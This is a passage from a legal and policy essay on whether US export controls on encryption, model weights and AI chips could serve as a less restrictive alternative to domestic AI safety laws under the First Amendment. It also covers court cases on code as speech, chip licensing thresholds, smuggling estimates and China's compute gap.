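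Martin indicated that the controls should face intermediate scrutiny. He quoted the Supreme Court's requirement that the government show its feared harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the regulation will relieve them in a direct and material way. In *Karn*, by contrast, Richey had refused to examine whether the controls did any good. Martin accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but he did not have enough evidence to decide whether it did in this case.

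The Sixth Circuit never applied the test. The Commerce Department had amended its rules in January 2000, after the appeal hearing, so the court sent the case back for Gwin to consider the new version. Gwin would first have to decide whether Junger could challenge those rules on their face. The appeals court held that source code was protected speech but did not decide whether the export controls were constitutional.

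### Did export controls leave domestic speech alone?

The controls can look narrow because they applied only to exports. An American could email encryption code to another American in the same city without government permission. If this limit made the controls constitutional, it would support the developer's claim that export controls burden less speech than a domestic law regulating developers.

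But Richey found the controls narrowly tailored because Karn had other ways to spread information about cryptography, including the printed book. He distinguished between paper and a disk, rather than between an American and a foreign audience.

Fletcher rejected the export-only argument, though only in a footnote. She reasoned that the right at stake was Bernstein's right to speak, so limiting the controls to exports did not reduce the burden on him. Losing a foreign audience burdens a speaker even if every American can still listen. She added that the rules also affected domestic speech, since they covered conversations with foreign nationals in the United States and internet sites that foreigners could reach.

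The internet weakened the distinction between exporting and publishing but did not remove it. If Junger had put a program on a public web page for his students in Cleveland, someone in Berlin could have downloaded it, so he would have needed a licence unless he took adequate precautions to keep foreign visitors out. He could still have handed the program to an American student in class, because private sharing among Americans remained unrestricted. Martin noted that posting encryption software online counted as an export, but he did not discuss how this affected tailoring.

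The judges also drew different conclusions from the exception for print. Richey took the free circulation of the book as evidence that the control on the disk was narrow. Nelson thought the exception showed that the government cared about what code does, not about the ideas in it. Patel thought the exception defeated the purpose of the controls, because a hostile government could buy the book.

Patel's objection raises a problem for export controls on model weights. If developers remain free to post weights online, the controls burden little speech, but foreign governments can download the weights. If the controls cover public posting, they might limit who gets the weights, but they also stop Americans from publishing to one another. The more effective the controls are, the harder it is to call them less restrictive than domestic mandates. Chip controls avoid this problem because exporting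 a chip does not involve publishing anything.

### What the rulings are worth as precedent

Of the rulings for the plaintiffs, only the Sixth Circuit's in *Junger* is still binding precedent, and only on courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Fletcher's opinion is much better known, but it was withdrawn and so binds no court, even in California, where a challenge to SB 53 would probably begin. The rulings by Richey and Patel don't bind other judges either, because they are trial court decisions. Judges may still find all three persuasive. The Supreme Court took none of the three cases, and other appeals courts have since revisited the status of code, notably the Second Circuit in *Corley* (2001) and the Third Circuit in 2026.

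EFF, the digital rights group that challenged the encryption controls in the 1990s, has invoked these cases against the 2026 export order on Anthropic's models, crediting them with helping to establish that "code is speech". That is a fair description of *Junger* for source code. It does not follow that the First Amendment protects object code or model weights, which people do not normally read, and the Sixth Circuit did not hold that the government's encryption controls went too far.

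None of these courts had to compare export controls with a domestic mandate. The plaintiffs were challenging export controls, whereas a developer challenging an AI safety law would propose them as the less restrictive alternative, which makes the cases harder to use. *Karn* is the most favourable to a control on software, but only because Judge Richey deferred to the President, and a government defending a federal safety mandate could ask for the same deference.

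The reasoning in *Bernstein* would be a bigger obstacle to the argument. A developer can hardly offer a licence for publishing model weights as the less restrictive alternative if that licence would be unconstitutional. The developer would have to propose a licensing system that, unlike the one Bernstein faced, had firm deadlines and prompt access to a court.

### The domestic mandate that Congress did not pass

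While these lawsuits were under way, the government was also considering domestic encryption requirements. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting phone calls. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two government agencies would hold the parts of each chip's key so that investigators with legal authority could unscramble the calls. Private buyers did not have to use the chip, and few wanted it. Later proposals applied a similar idea to software under the name "key recovery".

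In 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, urged Congress to require encryption products in the United States to provide such access. That September, the House Intelligence Committee rewrote a bill meant to relax export controls. Its version would have required new encryption products sold in the country from 2000 to let investigators obtain the readable text quickly. The House Commerce Committee rejected a similar proposal the same month, and Congress passed neither version. The export controls remained in force throughout the debate.

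A developer could find some support in a 1996 report on encryption policy by the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. The report, requested by the Defense Department, recommended that no law bar anyone from making, selling or using any form of encryption within the United States. It also recommended relaxing export controls gradually without abolishing them. This resembles the developer's position that AI should be free of restrictions domestically but subject to some export controls. But the council was giving policy advice, not deciding what the Constitution required.

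Export controls would also have been a poor substitute for key escrow. The controls were meant to help American intelligence agencies read foreign messages, whereas the FBI wanted to read the messages of suspects in the United States. Those suspects could buy American encryption software without anyone exporting it, so even perfectly enforced controls would not have helped investigators who had a wiretap warrant. Export controls would be a poor substitute for an AI safety law that deals with accidents inside a developer's own data centre for the same reason, since those accidents can happen without anything being exported.

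The controls did affect Americans indirectly, however. The December 1996 rules gave more favourable treatment to products with key recovery. Companies could also export products without it if the keys were no longer than 56 bits and the company promised to develop recoverable products. The government was using export licences to encourage a feature that Congress had not required at home. Because many companies preferred to sell one version of a product worldwide, the export limits also influenced what Americans could buy.

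Fletcher quoted the National Research Council's finding that software vendors felt they were "at the mercy of the export control regulators" and had an incentive to withhold criticism. A developer that depends on BIS for licences might feel the same pressure. A court comparing export controls with a disclosure law should therefore consider speech that a licensing system discourages as well as speech it forbids.

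The January 2000 amendments ended the licence requirement for most publication of encryption source code. Martin wrote that other encryption software in electronic form still required a licence, subject to exceptions. The government relaxed its export controls without getting the domestic mandate the FBI had wanted. It is hard to read this history as proof that export controls had met the FBI's needs.

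The rule that replaced the licence is also awkward for the developer's argument. People who published encryption source code had to notify the government but no longer needed its permission. Here, a duty to provide information was the less restrictive alternative to an export control. The comparison with SB 53 is imperfect, because emailing a notice about code is much less demanding than publishing an assessment of catastrophic risk. But it suggests that a court should not assume that an export licence burdens speech less than a reporting duty.

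## Whether model weights, model access and chips are covered by the First Amendment

At most, the encryption cases established that the First Amendment covers source code, which people write partly for one another to read. An AI law may regulate things that look much less like speech, such as a file of model weights or a shipment of chips. For each of these, a court must first decide whether the First Amendment applies, which lawyers call the question of coverage. The court considers less restrictive alternatives only if it does apply, and the government may still win if it can justify the burden on speech.

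### Corley and the three audiences for code

In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court covering New York, considered DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption on DVDs. Film studios use that encryption so that only licensed players can show the discs. Corley had posted DeCSS online, and a trial judge ordered him to take it down under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans trafficking in tools that break such digital locks.

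The court distinguished three audiences for code: the computer, the person who uses the program, and other programmers. It said that giving commands to a computer is never speech in the constitutional sense, while communicating with a user may or may not be. In an earlier case, *Vartuli*, the same court considered Recurrence, software that issued instructions on when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers told customers to obey it "with no second-guessing". The court let the government require the sellers to register because customers were meant to follow the instructions mechanically rather than think about them.

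Programmers who share code with each other engage in speech, because a programmer who reads code learns something about how to instruct a computer. The judges saw no reason to treat code differently from a recipe just because it needs a computer instead of an oven. But they saw an important difference in that a person can run a program with one click without understanding any of its code, while a recipe does nothing until a cook understands it and acts on it.

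The Second Circuit treated DeCSS as partly speech and partly a tool, and applied intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted only its function as a tool. The court compared the law to a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would be content-neutral even if some of the keys were engraved with slogans.

Corley lost even though the judges could see a less restrictive alternative, which was to punish people who unlocked films without permission and leave the program alone. The judges said that a content-neutral law does not have to use the least restrictive means, and that the defendants had not suggested any narrower way to prevent instant worldwide distribution of the program. A developer who proposed export controls instead of a limit on releasing weights could expect a similar answer. *Corley* binds federal trial judges in New York, where a challenge to the RAISE Act would probably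 begin.

### The Third Circuit's test for code

The issue returned to the courts in a dispute over files for 3D-printed guns. In May 2013 the State Department ordered Cody Wilson, founder of the Texas company Defense Distributed, to remove the company's gun files from the internet, because posting them where foreigners could download them counted as an unlicensed export. According to von Sohsten's *Is Code Protected Speech?*, the Fifth Circuit refused in 2016 to let the company post the files while its lawsuit continued, but did not decide whether they were speech. The majority reasoned that the files could not be recalled once they were online, while a wrongly silenced company could still publish later. That reasoning would apply equally to model weights. The government settled in 2018, and a State Department spokesman later said the Justice Department had expected to lose on First Amendment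 grounds.

New Jersey then made it a crime to give anyone in the state digital instructions that may be used to program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part, unless the recipient is a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, challenged the law. On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, unanimously upheld the dismissal of their case. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the company's request for Supreme Court review, reprints Judge Krause's opinion.

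Krause agreed with the other appeals courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but she held that courts cannot assume it does, because code is "inherently functional". A person who claims protection must show that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas. She therefore rejected the rule in *Junger*, which she read as covering all source code. She also rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to a musical score, reasoning that composing and playing music are always expressive, while some code only makes a machine do something.

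She pointed out that laws against viruses and ransomware do not automatically violate the First Amendment. This is true, but it does little to support her rule. A court could accept that the First Amendment covers a virus and still uphold a ban on spreading it, because the government has an obvious interest in preventing the damage.

Her answer to the company's claim that its files were "information" is more persuasive. Courts have treated aeronautical charts as technical tools, closer to a compass than to a book, even though charts are full of information. Krause instead told courts to consider:

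- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how the writer or user interacts with it;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom;
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both;
- what it communicates, if anything.

She did not explain how much weight each consideration carries, and she never applied them to the gun files. The plaintiffs' complaint listed many file formats without explaining which files could program a printer, how people used them or what ideas they conveyed. Krause found its assertion that every file expressed "technical, scientific, artistic, and political matter" too vague. The trial judge had invited the plaintiffs to add details, but they declined. Wilson, quoted by Courthouse News, called the ruling "a purposeful evasion of the question". The Third Circuit has not decided whether gun files are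 speech, and its ruling offers even less guidance on model weights. A developer suing there would need to describe in detail who uses its weights and what they learn from them.

Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to take the case on August 10, 2026 (No. 26-184). It argues that the appeals courts now disagree about when the function of code matters. Under *Junger*, a judge considers function when deciding how far the government may regulate code, whereas under Krause's approach function can be a reason not to apply the First Amendment at all. The company points out that courts treat threats and incitement as speech, despite the harm they do, before deciding whether the government may punish them. It says courts should treat code the same way. A federal trial judge in Florida adopted Krause's five considerations two weeks after her ruling, in *CTRLPew LLC v. Chiu*.

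New Jersey at first waived its right to respond to the petition. The justices asked for a response on September 24, and the state filed its brief opposing review on November 25, according to the Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). By early December the docket showed no decision on whether to hear the case. The request for a response is a sign of interest from at least one justice but does not guarantee review, as Edwards (2026) explains in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*. The petition also asks whether the lawsuit should have gone back to Texas, so the Supreme Court could take the case and rule only on that question.

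### Applying the test to AI

Krause wrote her considerations for code, but they are also useful for comparing the things that an AI law might regulate.

| Consideration | Research paper with source code | File of weights | User's exchange with a hosted model | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Prose and readable code | Billions of numbers | Usually ordinary language, processed by software | A physical object |
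| How people use it | They read it, and may run the code | They load it into a computer to run the model; a few study it | They read the answer, or let the model act on it | They run software on it |
| Who communicates with whom | Researchers with one another | Mostly a developer with a machine | A user with a model, and often later with other people | Nobody |
| Purpose | To explain a method and let others test it | To make the model work | To get information, write something or complete a task | To do arithmetic |
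| What it communicates | Ideas about how to build or test a model | Disputed | Whatever the prompt and answer contain | Nothing |

The First Amendment clearly protects research papers. Mark and Scher think it probably also covers the algorithms that developers use to train and run models, because engineers write them, discuss them and learn them in graduate courses. If the government classified AI research, they expect courts to treat this as a prior restraint, and the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think commercial research might receive less protection than academic research.

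A file of weights is much harder to classify. Most people who download one want to run the model, so they use the file as a machine part. But some researchers study weights to find out how a model represents facts or reaches its answers. Krause's test depends on which use a law burdens, so the First Amendment might cover sending weights to a research group but not posting the same file for anyone to run. A developer challenging a limit on open release would want to emphasise the research use, while the state would emphasise that most people download weights to run the model.

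Mark and Scher compare weights to object code and conclude that the First Amendment probably does not cover them. However, this comparison helps a state less than it seems to. In *Bernstein*, Judge Fletcher left the status of object code open, and in *Corley* the Second Circuit was willing to protect object code as well as source code when programmers share it, because a person can understand it. A state defending its law in New York would do better to stress that a skilled programmer can read object code with effort, while nobody can read billions of weights and work out what the model will say.

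An exchange with a hosted model looks far more like speech, because it usually consists of words that a person writes and reads. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects a model's output as an extension of the user's speech, even if the user cannot predict it exactly. They do not think the model itself has speech rights. They also consider the rights of listeners, since the Supreme Court has protected Americans who wanted to receive foreign propaganda, even though the foreign speakers may have had no constitutional rights. But they caution that a sound is not speech just because someone hears it.

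These arguments are weaker when a model acts as an agent. If a user tells it to test a company's network for weaknesses and never reads the commands it writes, the commands pass only between machines, and *Vartuli* suggests that a court could treat them as conduct. But the same subscription might also involve protected speech, such as when the user asks for help with an essay, and a law that cut off all access would still burden that speech.

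Of the three, chips are the most clearly outside the First Amendment. A licence requirement for powerful processors applies whether the buyer wants to train a chatbot, forecast the weather or design an aircraft. Any effect on speech is indirect, and the government has no reason to care what the buyer wants to say. A developer might object, with some force, that it needs chips to produce speech, and that a law denying printing presses to newspapers would raise an obvious free speech problem. But that law would single out speakers, which a general licence requirement for chips does not do.

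### The dispute over whether weights are speech

The law professor Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights mainly tell a computer how to respond to an input. He illustrates this with the source code for a tiny model and its weights, shown side by side. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert must run the model or analyse it with other software to tell what the weights mean. He accepts that there is no sharp line between speech and function, but puts weights comfortably on the side of function.

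Rozenshtein relies partly on an objection that the legal scholar Orin Kerr made to *Junger* in 2000. The Sixth Circuit had protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Kerr replied that everything communicates information about itself. He argued that the best way to teach someone how a padlock works may be to let them take one apart, and that robbing a bank is an excellent demonstration of how to rob a bank. If this were enough to make something speech, the First Amendment would cover every object and act. Krause used the bank robbery example in her opinion.

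One reply is that a programming language, unlike a padlock, exists partly so that people can communicate. Programmers know that colleagues will read their source code, so they choose names and add comments to make it clearer. Another reply, which Defense Distributed makes about code in general, is that courts can deal with dangerous functions after they accept that something is speech, so they would not need to sort every file into speech or non-speech at the start.

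The reply about language is convincing for source code but does not help much with weights, because nobody writes weights for people to read. A developer who says that publishing weights lets researchers learn how the model works is in much the same position as the person handing over the padlock, since people can also learn a great deal by taking apart a lock. The reply about timing could still succeed if the Supreme Court adopts it, but a court would first have to find that weights communicate something.

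The lawyer Paradis (2024) argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that the First Amendment covers the weights of language models. He leaves aside models trained on things like protein structures. In his view, weights are data rather than instructions, because separate algorithms do the calculating while the weights represent the text the model learned from, and that text is speech. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that compiling and presenting other people's speech is itself expressive, and Paradis argues that developers make the same kind of editorial choices when they select training data.

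Paradis was partly responding to an article by Rozenshtein and two other legal scholars, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield. They had argued that weights are almost never anyone's expression, because no human writes them or can read them. Paradis answers that nobody can read the marks on a CD-ROM either, and that nearly all electronic speech is unreadable until software decodes it. He adds that a model can have a point of view, because one trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC.

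This avoids Kerr's objection, because Paradis claims that weights represent the world in a way that reflects their developers' choices, not that they are expressive merely because they contain information about themselves. But the distinction between data and instructions cannot settle whether the First Amendment covers weights. Aeronautical charts are data too. The plaintiffs in the New Jersey case called their files "mere information stores" that do not run by themselves, and Krause still wanted to know how people used them and what ideas they conveyed.

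The comparison with a CD-ROM is also weak because software decodes the disc to recover what someone put on it, whereas a language model produces new text that its developer may never have imagined. Paradis acknowledges that weights are much further removed from the original text than an ordinary compressed file, but he sees nothing in existing case law that makes this difference decisive.

His argument is strongest against laws that target a model's point of view. If a state banned models trained on left-wing newspapers, it would be absurd to defend the ban by saying that weights are only numbers. But a limit on releasing very capable models would not necessarily deserve strict scrutiny. *Corley* suggests that even if weights count as speech, a court could apply intermediate scrutiny to a law that regulates them because of what they can do.

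However, the distinction between function and expression is less clear for a model than it was for DeCSS. DeCSS caused harm by unlocking films, whether or not anyone learned something from reading its code. A model could cause harm by giving someone instructions for making a biological weapon. A state that restricts the model because of that danger is at least partly concerned with information that a person would read and understand. A developer could therefore argue that the law is content-based and must pass strict scrutiny. That argument would be harder to make about a model that carries out cyberattacks by itself, because the harm would not depend on anyone reading its output.

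### Users' rights

Users may have a better claim than developers. Rozenshtein concedes that restricting weights could violate the rights of people who want to use the model. The government cannot simply ban a video game, even though players never read its object code, because the game's protection depends on what it lets them experience. A model that helps someone write a novel or understand a political dispute seems at least as deserving of protection.

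Rozenshtein answers that most people do not need the weights, because they use closed models or reach models over the internet. This answer is weaker for a journalist who will not send confidential documents to a company's servers, or a researcher who needs to modify the model. It would fail if the government also restricted hosted access.

Rozenshtein also acknowledges that a person might release weights as a protest against AI regulation. A court would then apply the *O'Brien* test, which the government would probably pass because its interest in preventing dangerous uses of the model is unrelated to the protest.

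### What this means for the export control argument

Suppose a state forbids developers to release the weights of a very capable model without approval. If the First Amendment does not cover weights, the state does not have to show that the approval requirement is better than export controls. The developer's first premise fails for that part of the law, so the court does not consider the other four. The state would still have to respect any separate right that users have to access the model.

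If the First Amendment covers model weights, a developer challenging a domestic safety mandate can argue that export controls are a less restrictive alternative, but a federal licence for exporting weights would also burden speech. The developer would do better to propose chip controls as the alternative.

Duties to publish burden speech whether or not model weights count as speech. A drug is not speech, but a law dictating what its manufacturer must publish about it still regulates the manufacturer's speech. Likewise, a developer could concede that weights are not speech and still object on First Amendment grounds to having to write and publish a catastrophic-risk summary under SB 53.

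The most favourable comparison for a developer is therefore between a duty to publish and a licence to export chips. The developer would still have to explain how controlling chip sales could serve the same purpose as a public safety report.

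## Chip export controls and how well they have worked

A developer that proposes chip controls as an alternative to a publication duty needs to know what those controls achieve. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It has changed the rules repeatedly, twice in 2026 alone, so the developer would also have to specify which version it means.

### Which chips need a licence

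The 2022 rule set two limits, one on how fast a chip calculates and one on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. A chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which exchanged data slowly enough to stay under the second limit. BIS dropped that limit in October 2023, and both chips then needed a licence.

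BIS measures calculating speed as total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

Chips work faster on short numbers than on long ones, so multiplying the speed by the length makes the results roughly comparable. If a chip can handle several lengths, the highest result counts.

Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. After the 2023 rule, Nvidia designed a slower chip for China, the H20. It performs 148 trillion such operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368.

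A chip with a TPP below 4,800 can still need a licence if its performance is high for its area. BIS calculates this performance density by dividing TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. At that density, the licence requirement starts at a TPP of 2,400, 32 above the H20's.

The H20 also shows a weakness in TPP, which does not measure memory. The chip calculates much more slowly than the H100 but moves data in and out of memory faster, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. TPP therefore understated the H20's usefulness.

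### Which buyers need a licence

The October 2023 rule extended the licence requirement, with a presumption of denial, to Macau and all 22 countries under a US arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A presumption of denial means that BIS will refuse a licence unless the exporter persuades it otherwise. The embargoed countries (Country Group D:5 in the regulations) include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

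The licence requirement also applies abroad to any firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of these countries. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, needs a licence for the same chips as its parent in Shanghai. The withdrawal of the 2025 AI diffusion rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers, left some doubt about this, but BIS confirmed the requirement in guidance of May 31, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5*, 2026).

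### The reversals on H20 and H200 chips

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, reports that China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by April 2025, when the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for them. According to the report, the department lifted the restriction in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip.

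In December 2025, within nine months of restricting the H20, the US government reversed course when President Donald Trump announced that it would allow sales of the much stronger H200. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so its total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times that of the H20. It also has better memory than the H100.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15. It moved some exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below a new limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 is well above the TPP limit.

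To get case-by-case review, the exporter must certify several things:

- sales to China will not delay any order from an American customer;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment to confirm the chips' specifications.

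The exporter must also list remote users who are located in, or whose ultimate owners are in, any of eight named places, including China, Russia and Iran. Exports to Chinese companies' data centres outside China still face a presumption of denial. So a Chinese company may have a better chance of getting H200s for a site in China than for one in Malaysia, even though American officials could presumably inspect the chips more easily in Malaysia.

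The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips. But *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026.

These reversals affect the legal argument. A developer could propose the stricter controls of early 2025 instead of the current ones. But the state could answer that the federal government had those controls and chose to relax them.

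### The November 2026 rule on data centres

Until recently, a Chinese company could rent computing power from a data centre abroad even if it was not allowed to buy the chips. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

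A new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for chips if the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. The rule does not treat renting computing power as an export.

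Suppose a data centre in Japan has 10,000 H100s. If it rents 500 of them to Chinese companies, it stays under the threshold. If it rents out 1,000, their combined TPP is about 15.8 million, which is over the threshold, and anyone who knowingly supplies chips for that purpose needs a licence. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites that function as one. The rule also applies if an operator buys chips for another purpose and later starts renting them to Chinese companies.

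The threshold is low compared with frontier training. It would take 760 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, more than four years to reach the 10^26 operations that bring a developer under SB 53. BIS is therefore trying to control much smaller projects abroad than California regulates, although many customers below the limit could together still have a lot of computing power.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of concern that chips sent there end up in China. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent can qualify for an exclusion. Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is taking public comments until January 19, so it may still change the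 rule.

The bureau announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

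The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cited unnamed sources who said the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

### How many chips reached China illegally

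Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

The researchers combined two estimates. For the first, they added up the cases in criminal charges and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, they used journalists' reports from China to estimate the number of dealers selling banned chips and each dealer's annual sales, which gave 700,000.

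The two medians are reassuringly close, but each depends on a guess about undetected smuggling. The researchers assumed in the first estimate that authorities and journalists detect about 25 percent of smuggled computing power, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent. They based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be quite different from those for chip smuggling.

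One large case has also become less certain since the report came out in April 2026. About 111,000 of the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents came from chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre company. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, according to Grunewald, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI had already allowed for the possibility that none of these chips reached China, which would cut the total from known cases by more than a third.

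Trade records provide separate evidence of possible smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats this discrepancy as a sign of smuggling, though the discrepancy does not prove what was in the shipments.

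Smuggling has probably grown. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Epoch AI's median estimates rise from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because smugglers moved to more powerful chips. The temporary restriction on the H20 may also have pushed buyers towards the black market. The Financial Times, which Epoch AI cites, found that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips entered China illegally between April and July 2025.

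Smuggled chips account for 3 percent of the world's computing power but a third of China's, and the second figure is the one that matters for judging the controls. Nvidia has described smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", as Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports, but that is a fair description only of the global figure.

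The share grows when chips rented remotely are included. Grunewald thinks that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of the computing power available to China. Most of the renting was legal before November 2026, so it reflected a gap in the rules rather than a failure to enforce them.

China's total AI computing power is also uncertain. One analyst for ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips, including estimated access to Western cloud services, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague estimated how much computing power China's AI services would need and got 2.8 million. The agreement is only limited evidence that the figures are right, because the colleague described the second method as much more of a guess and published the result a day after the first figure appeared.

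### How far China is behind in computing power

Even with this much smuggling, Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that an Inner Mongolia site owned by Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

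Satellite images don't show the chips inside a building, so Cottier and Bye looked at the cooling equipment. AI chips give off a lot of heat, and the size and number of a building's cooling units show roughly how much power the machines inside can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Three were running, with moving fans and what looked like water vapour visible in the images.

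They then used Huawei's estimated sales to work out which chips would have filled the three buildings, and arrived at about 105,000 of its 910C chips, each with roughly three-quarters of an H100's performance, and 8,000 of an older model. Their 90 percent range for the site is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even the top of that range is only about 12 percent of Colossus 2.

Cottier and Bye think two other sites in China probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. The gap would still be very large. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

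Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. They attribute much of Huawei's difficulty to export controls, which cover chip-making equipment as well as finished chips. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory placed beside an AI processor. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

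*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers want more than it can make. This suggests that chips are scarce in China.

Smuggling matters more because Huawei's output is so small. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its main AI chip, the 910C, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips have supplied China with about the same amount of computing power.

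It is harder to say how much of the shortage the American controls caused. Without them, Chinese companies would almost certainly have bought many more Nvidia chips between 2022 and 2025. But since July 2025 the Chinese government has restricted imports of the H20, a chip the United States was willing to let Nvidia sell, so Beijing's own policy caused at least part of the recent shortage.

### Why Chinese models are only months behind

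The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecasts a possible lag of up to nine months, though any such figure depends on which models and tests a researcher compares. Still, that is a modest lag for a country whose main chip designer produces about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

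Part of the explanation may be distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer still needs chips, but it can learn from the results of someone else's expensive training. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

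In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere do use it, and it is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

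If Chinese developers rely mainly on distillation, they would probably fall further behind without access to American models. If their own research matters more, cutting off access would achieve less. In either case, chip licensing does not stop anyone from collecting a model's answers to train their own.

Chinese developers are also learning to work with Chinese chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported earlier that DeepSeek still ran most of its work for users on Western chips, and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. By December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

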